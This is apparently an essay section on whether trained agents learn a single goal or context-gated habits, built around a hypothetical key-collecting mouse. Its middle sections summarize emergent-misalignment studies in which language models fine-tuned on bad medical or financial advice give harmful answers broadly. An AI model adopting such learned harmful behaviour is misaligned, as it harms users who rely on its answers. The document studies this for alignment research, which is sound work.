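Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory predicts a less unified result. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever computations were active just before it, along with their connection to the situation at the time. This produces a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions in situations like those where it led to reward. A child who has often enjoyed juice acquires a shard that favours plans leading to juice, mainly when juice seems available. In an interview with Filan (2023), Pope discusses whether advanced AI will pursue one coherent objective or a mixture of desires that different contexts activate.

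A mouse with a context-gated habit would be consistent with shard theory. Its attraction to keys developed in old mazes, and a correction in grey mazes could weaken it there while leaving it active elsewhere. But the theory also allows the attraction to spread to new situations, or a stronger shard to override it. It therefore makes a gated habit plausible but doesn't predict which features the gate will use.

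In a forum discussion, one AI safety researcher argued against shard theory on the grounds that trained networks favour compact solutions, and that one search procedure with a simple objective is more compact than many computations that each respond to particular situations. Another participant replied that a network can compress its objectives too, by storing a generator that produces a goal from the situation instead of storing a goal for every situation. A third wondered whether this was only a difference in wording, since the single goal of winning also leads to different aims in chess and football. The second participant answered that a process for choosing goals is not itself a goal.

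The reply shows that contextual goals needn't take many bits to represent, but it doesn't show that they take fewer than a single goal. Suppose that of the 40 bits for "open chests", 35 describe how to seek a kind of object and 5 name the kind. A generator that adds keys in brown mazes can reuse the 35 bits, but it needs 5 more to name keys and about 5 for the gate, for a total of about 50. If "open chests" fits every training level, the extra ten bits don't increase reward, and the prior 2⁻ᴷ favours the fixed goal by about a thousand to one.

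A generator takes less to represent than a single goal when training rewards different aims in different situations, or when the network has no single concept that covers them. It can also need fewer new bits if the network already has an attraction to keys, because removing that attraction everywhere may take more change than blocking it in one context. The two sides of the exchange can therefore both be right about simplicity if one counts everything needed to represent the goal and the other counts only what training must add to the existing network.

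In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo objects that shard theory treats shards as too weakly goal-directed. He quotes the original account's claim that most shards optimize only as much as "a bacterium or a thermostat" does. He would prefer a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into subagents that become more goal-directed at higher levels. His essay on systematization adds that shards might form coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. An attraction to keys could lose its influence this way, even if no correction ever targeted it.

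*Value Formation* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) describes how contextual goals might come first and a unified goal later. In this account, a network starts with many heuristics, each recommending actions in certain situations, and training then adds a general planner. Directing the planner at the training objective would bypass the heuristics and everything they encode about how to act well, so reward would fall at first. Because a greedy training process makes only changes that improve performance immediately, it would instead let the heuristics direct the planner, by giving it problems to solve or by overriding its answers.

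Ruthenis argues that the planner could later work out what each heuristic was for and combine their aims into one goal. Conflicting heuristics waste effort, and going through a long list of them before every action takes time. But the combined goal inherits the heuristics' faults. If the mouse's heuristics include an attraction to keys, the combined goal may also include keys.

This argument depends more on the order of training than on the length of the final policy, since a short policy doesn't help if every path to it begins with a loss of reward. It also assumes that the environment is too complicated for the heuristics to handle and that the network can't easily represent the objective. In the mouse's maze, chests are visible and opening one brings immediate reward, so training could connect a planner to chests without losing much reward. The argument is stronger where the designers'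 goal is abstract and the network has no concept of it when it starts to plan.

### Computation time

Planning can also take far longer than following a habit. A mouse that compared every order of visiting ten keys would have to check 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A mouse with a habit of going to the nearest remaining key would make at most ten comparisons before each trip.

How much this favours the habit depends on how the code counts running time. One method adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the description. Checking all the orders then adds only about 22 bits to a planner that already takes 300 bits to describe. If every step instead adds a fixed amount, or if the network must act after a fixed number of layers, exhaustive search is ruled out however short its description is. Practical planners avoid most of this search by breaking a problem into parts and reusing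 earlier results.

Ngo once thought of systematization as a trade-off between simplicity and speed, but changed his mind partly because an agent can reuse its reasoning across many actions. It can work out that a certain means usually serves its goal, store that conclusion, and follow it by default. He adds that unsystematic values can be slow too, since an agent may have to deliberate at length whenever they conflict.

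Storing conclusions blurs the distinction between a unified goal and a gated habit. A mouse that wants only to open chests might store the conclusion "collect keys" and reconsider it only when something prompts it to, and that prompt acts as a gate. If grey walls prompt it and brown walls don't, the mouse collects all ten keys in a brown maze, even though its network represents the intended goal throughout. Predicting its behaviour would then require knowing both that the network represents the goal and when the mouse checks its habits against that goal.

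Psychologists often describe human thought as having a fast system that makes errors and a slow one that is accurate. *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* (2021) examines why there should be two systems rather than one or many. It argues that additional systems make behaviour more flexible, but choosing between them, which is the gate's role, takes time and effort. The best number of systems depends on how much the environment varies and how hard it is to tell which system to use. For the mouse, an obvious mark such as a red floor makes switching easy, so keeping two ways of acting takes less effort.

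### A model of habit and control as compression

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, built a working model in which description length determines how habit and control share the work. The minimum description length principle recommends choosing the model M of some data D that minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe how the data depart from it. A simple model leaves more to correct, while a complicated one costs more to state.

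Moskovitz and colleagues apply this to an agent with two policies. A control policy π chooses the actions, and a default policy π₀ tries to capture the regular patterns in what π does. Training maximizes

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)],

where E[R] is the expected total reward and λ sets how much description length matters. The term L(π₀) charges for the complexity of the default, and L(π | π₀) charges for each departure of control from it. In the model, both policies are recurrent networks of the same design with the same inputs. Noise in the default network's connections makes it costly for that network to carry more information than it needs.

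In one simulation, a cue showed which of two locations the agent had to reach. One location was the goal more often during training. The complete agent went wherever the cue indicated. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent location. They had also added a layer that showed which inputs the default network used, and found that this network had learned to disregard the cue.

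The model behaved similarly on the Stroop task, in which people see the name of one colour printed in another and must either read the word or name the colour of the print. In training, reading was more common than colour naming. The default network responded to the written word whatever the instruction, and the control network overrode it when the instruction was to name the colour.

A compressed default might drop the cue because control can make up for the missing cue in fewer bits than the default would need to read it. For example, suppose the agent should go to location A in 90% of attempts and B in the rest. A default that doesn't use the cue does best by giving A a probability of 0.9. Control then needs log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits when the agent goes to A and log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits when it goes to B, or 0.47 bits on average. If reading the cue would add 20 bits to the default, it would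 take 43 attempts to save that many bits in control. If A is right 99% of the time, it would take 248 attempts. The rarer the exceptions, the longer a simple habit with occasional corrections uses fewer total bits.

In this precise sense, an agent can save bits by keeping a habit that is sometimes wrong. Moskovitz and colleagues also report that, after practice on related tasks, their agent learned new ones faster than an agent without the penalty on description length. An old habit may therefore persist partly because it is a good starting point for many tasks.

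The model is less direct evidence about a trained mouse. It reproduces broad patterns in human behaviour, such as patients with frontal brain damage heading for familiar destinations instead of the ones they were told to reach. The researchers gave the agent separate default and control networks from the start, so the simulations show how two networks divide the work but leave open whether a single network would form the same division. In the complete agent, the control network can also overrule the default network anywhere. The habit would reappear in an untried maze only if the control network failed to detect that it was needed there.

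The objective also has no separate penalty for the complexity of the control network, although it penalizes the default network's complexity and departures from the default. In the mouse's budget, this counts the bits needed to describe the habit but not the planner's 300 bits. The omission matters for the comparison with a unified goal, because a code that counted both networks' complexity could favour a single goal over a supervised habit, or a gate with a short description over either.

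## What experiments measure about the cost of each solution

The bit counts in the mouse example were invented, because nobody can measure a policy's description length from a trained network. Experimenters can measure other properties of a solution, such as how large its weights must be, how much noise it tolerates, and how many examples the network needs before a general rule replaces a set of special cases.

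### Forcing bad advice to stay narrow

Soligo and colleagues compared a conditional and an unconditional version of the same bad behaviour in experiments first described in 2025. They fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Because every example is medical, the data fit both a conditional policy, "give bad advice on medical questions", and an unconditional one, "give harmful answers to everything". The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones, so it had learned something close to the unconditional policy.

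Soligo and colleagues then tried to produce a model that was harmful only on medical questions. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing the bad advice to about a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

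A direct penalty on change in other domains worked better. Training minimized

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training answer. The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and it is zero if they are identical. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

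With a weaker penalty, a model could look narrow, but scaling up the weights that fine-tuning had added brought the general misalignment back. Soligo and colleagues therefore used models trained with a stronger penalty for their comparison, since these stayed narrow under the same scaling.

### Loss, size and noise

The experiments compared the two solutions in three kinds of add-on to a middle layer of the network. One was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activity. The other two were low-rank adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32, which add a restricted set of new weights while the original ones stay frozen.

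The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying each trained add-on by a range of scale factors and recording the training loss at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger parameter norm to reach its lowest loss. The general solution's lowest loss was also lower than the narrow solution's.

To measure stability, they replaced the trained weights *x* with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

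where *y* is noise at right angles to *x* and ε sets its share. If *y* is as long as *x*, this changes the direction of the weights without changing their size. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The models became generally misaligned again.

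The method accounts for part of the difference in loss. Training for the general solution minimized only the medical loss, while training for the narrow solution also included a penalty, which can only raise the lowest achievable medical loss. The return to general misalignment is more informative, because the narrow model already gave bad medical advice and nothing in the remaining data required it to misbehave elsewhere. The add-ons may also have made a gate unusually hard to build. A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so its effect can depend on the subject only through how later layers respond to it.

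The general solution's answers, however, diverged from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, on both medical and general questions. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for diverging from the starting model could be larger for the general solution, even though its parameter norm is smaller.

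In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. The differences were small and shrank as the researchers tested on more questions. The schedules therefore did not reveal a well-fitting solution with much less general misalignment, although all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight settings.

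### Why a gate might raise the loss

Both solutions give bad medical advice, so it is unclear why the general one should fit medical examples better. In an online exchange about the results, one of the researchers conjectured that the narrow model has an imperfect "if medical" gate. When the gate misses a medical question, the model would assign a very low probability to the bad answer in the training data, which makes the log loss very large.

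For example, suppose the general model gives every training answer a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. The gated model gives 0.9 when its gate works and 0.001 when it misfires. If it misfires on 10% of questions, its average probability (0.81) is better than the general model's, but its average loss (0.79) is worse. The gated model has the lower loss only if the gate misfires on fewer than about 6% of questions.

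A reader objected that language models are very good at telling when a question is medical. The gate could stay open in doubtful cases without making a model say it would invite Hitler to dinner. With a misfire rate of 1%, the gated model in the example has a loss of only 0.17. The researcher had not yet checked which answers accounted for the difference in loss, so the conjecture remained untested.

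The reader suggested instead that training may produce a good version of a simple policy sooner, while a gated policy spends longer with a gate that works poorly. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Learning to follow that instruction everywhere might be easier than learning when to follow it. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the lowest-voted human-written answers to chemistry questions also produced broad misalignment. The highest-voted answers produced some too, though less, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning weakening earlier safety training, regardless of the answers' content.

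### When a gate is worth its cost

These results seem to conflict with those of Dubiński and colleagues, whose models behaved well until a cue resembled the harmful training data. The difference may come from what the rest of the training data penalized, but neither experiment establishes this.

When all the data are bad medical advice, a gate that limits harmful answers to medical questions has a drawback and no benefit, because no example penalizes harmful answers to other questions. If the data also include good answers to ordinary questions, the general solution, which gives harmful answers to all questions, incurs loss on every one of those examples. A gate that avoids this loss may then be the smaller change, even if it needs larger weights.

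Suppose both solutions fit the harmful examples equally well, but the gate adds 0.15 to the total loss because of its larger weights, and the general solution has an extra loss of 3 on each benign example. If a fraction *q* of the data is benign, those examples add 3*q* to the general solution's total loss. The general solution therefore has the lower total loss only when *q* is below 5%.

The results that Soligo and colleagues got by penalizing general misalignment are consistent with this account. The model stayed narrowly misaligned only while the penalty was applied. They also found that adding the penalty to a model that was already generally misaligned eventually made its misalignment narrow.

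Their results with mixed data are harder to explain. One mixture was five-sixths good advice, which should have penalized general misalignment heavily, yet the model remained generally misaligned. In GPT-4o, a much smaller share of benign data was enough to make ordinary answers look safe. It may be harder for an adapter in one layer to separate medical questions from other requests for advice than for a larger model to separate code from conversation. If so, counterexamples favour a gate only where the network can learn one easily.

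An experiment could test this by taking one generally misaligned model and one narrow model and training both on the same mixtures, with no penalty and with the share of benign data varied from zero upwards. If the interpretation is right, the narrow model should revert when the share is zero and stay narrow above some threshold, and the general model should develop a gate above a similar threshold. The threshold should also be higher for contexts that are harder for the network to recognize. The interpretation is wrong if the narrow model reverts however much benign data the mixture contains, or if its loss on the whole mixture stays above the general model's.

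Such an experiment would address only part of the question for the mouse. Before any correction, "take every key" is probably easier to learn than "take every key where the walls are brown", just as general misalignment was easier to learn than the narrow kind. Counterexamples rule out the first habit, which leaves the second habit and the intended goal. Soligo and colleagues did not measure a pair like that.

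### Learning an action before its limits

The number of examples a network needs to learn when to hold an action back is a more direct measure of how hard a gate is to learn. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught 25 conditional rules to Llama-3.1-8B. One rule was to ask for a recipient when a request for an email didn't include one. If the request did include one, the model had to output a label meaning that no rule applied.

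| Training examples per rule | Correct action on direct and reworded prompts | Correct action in new contexts | Correctly held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 89.3% | 68.0% |
| 8 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| 12 | 90.8% | 92.0% | 94.7% |

The model learned the actions from one or two examples per rule but needed many more to learn to withhold them. However, if the first two examples of each rule showed only cases where it applied, the model had no evidence of the rule's limits and no chance to learn the label. The original model also scored zero on withholding. The table therefore shows that a model can come to apply an action outside its proper context after little training, but it doesn't isolate how much training the gate requires.

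Other tasks in the same benchmark show that more examples do not always help the model distinguish cases that meet a rule from cases that don't. When the model learned that an outcome requires several completed steps, it rejected all incomplete procedures after four examples per rule, but only 72% of them after twelve. After twelve, it recognized completed procedures in more varied wording but also accepted more procedures that only looked complete.

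Ramnauth and Scassellati also confined training to different layers. Training late layers gave better accuracy on the action itself (93.1%, against 88.0% for middle layers), but training middle layers was better for holding back (85.8% against 64.2%), an advantage that recurred in all five models they tested. This suggests that an action and its gate can be partly separate in a network, as the formula for a gated habit assumes. But the models learned from labelled answers, and an agent that learns from reward may separate the two differently.

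### From memorized sums to a general rule

Two older lines of research measured the point at which a general solution replaces a collection of special cases. One concerns grokking (delayed generalization), to which Ngo compared value systematization. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in small networks that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 such problems.

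Varma and colleagues treat the network as a mixture of two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that produce answers. A memorizing circuit stores the training examples. A generalizing circuit represents numbers as rotations and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

Σ cos(ω(a + b − c)), summed over a few frequencies ω,

which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder. Training minimizes

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

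where L_fit is the loss on the training examples, ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, and α is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Both circuits fit the data, so weight decay favours the more efficient one, which needs less norm to give the correct answer a certain score.

The memorizing circuit must store every new example, so its norm should grow with the number of examples *D*. The generalizing circuit already handles new examples, so its norm should stay the same. If P_mem and P_gen are the norms that the two circuits need for equally confident answers, the critical dataset size is the value of *D* at which

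P_mem(D) = P_gen.

Varma and colleagues measured P_mem by training networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. The required norm rose with *D*, as predicted, but did not depend on *D* in networks that had generalized.

This account also predicted two effects that nobody had reported. In the first, called ungrokking, networks learned the general rule from all 12,769 problems and then trained further on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, their accuracy on the other problems fell sharply, often to nearly zero, although they had seen no new or conflicting examples. The strength of weight decay hardly affected this threshold.

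In the second, semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size ends up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and at least six generalized only partially. One reached 83% test accuracy.

The number of examples needed depended on the network's starting point. A network that began with random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the general rule kept about that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept". If the same is true of goals, a mouse that begins with a habit may need more counterexamples to lose it than a new mouse would need to avoid forming it.

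Their theory relies on weight decay, although grokking also occurs without it, more slowly. They suspect that other biases of gradient descent have a similar effect. In the later theory of *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), memorizing and generalizing solutions can both be stable near the boundary. A small learning rate then tends to keep the network heading toward the generalizing solution, while a large one leads it to the memorizing solution. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tries to predict where grokking begins from how fast networks memorize and generalize, and reports five cases of grokking beyond its predicted boundary. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) examines whether generalization keeps getting faster as the dataset grows beyond the size needed for it to happen at all.

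The memorizing circuit resembles the mouse's list of exceptions, which grew with each counterexample until the unified goal became shorter. Varma and colleagues measured a similar crossover in parameter norm. But their explanation requires that no circuits lie between memorization and the general rule, and a context-gated habit is one that does. If the norm of a gate on red floors, like the length of its description, doesn't grow with the number of red-floored mazes, adding more of them would never push the gated habit's norm above that of the unified goal.

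### The number and range of tasks

The other line of research concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on simple prediction tasks. Each task has a hidden list **w** of eight numbers. The model sees up to 16 inputs **x** with outputs y = **w**·**x** + noise, and predicts each output from the earlier pairs. The training data contained only *M* different tasks, with new inputs each time a task was used.

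A model can solve these tasks by memorizing the *M* lists. It then estimates **w** as a weighted average of them, giving list **w**ᵢ a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ²), summed over the earlier pairs,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, it can use ridge regression, a general method that requires no list of tasks:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here **X** and **y** contain the earlier inputs and outputs, and **I** is the identity matrix. The memorizing method is optimal on the *M* training tasks, and ridge regression is optimal on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

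The main model switched from the memorizing method to ridge regression when the number of tasks was between 16,384 and 32,768. Below this threshold, more examples of each task brought its predictions closer to the memorizing method. Above it, more examples brought them closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. A smaller model made the same switch at between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. In further tests, the threshold roughly doubled each time the length of **w** doubled.

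It helps designers to distinguish more tasks from more examples of the same tasks. A hundred thousand mazes that differ only in wall positions may amount to very few tasks. But the threshold of about 16,000 tasks comes from this regression problem and is little guide to how many kinds of maze a mouse would need.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. They model a transformer's predictions as an average of the predictions of the memorizing and generalizing methods, weighted by a Bayesian probability for each. With three fitted parameters, their model closely predicted transformers' behaviour throughout training, on regression and two other kinds of task.

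It also accounts for a reversal at intermediate diversity, where transformers first generalize and then memorize as training continues, because the memorizing solution's lower loss eventually outweighs its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time before this reversal grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above a critical diversity, the model settles on the generalizing solution and never memorizes. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a related contrast, in which test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

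Unlike these two methods, the mouse's surviving policies all earn the same reward in training, so none has an advantage that could build up over time. By the logic of Wurgaft and colleagues' model, the choice between the gated habit and the intended goal should then depend on their relative complexity, however long training lasts.

The new tasks in Raventós and colleagues' experiments also came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies a second kind of diversity, the range of directions in which the training tasks point. With enough tasks from a narrow range, a transformer handled new tasks within that range but failed on tasks pointing almost the opposite way. It began to succeed on those when the range reached about 120°, and making the network deeper did not change this threshold.

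The directions in that experiment vary continuously, so tasks outside the range still have something in common with those inside it. A mouse whose mazes are always lit gets no partial experience of darkness, however many tasks it is given.
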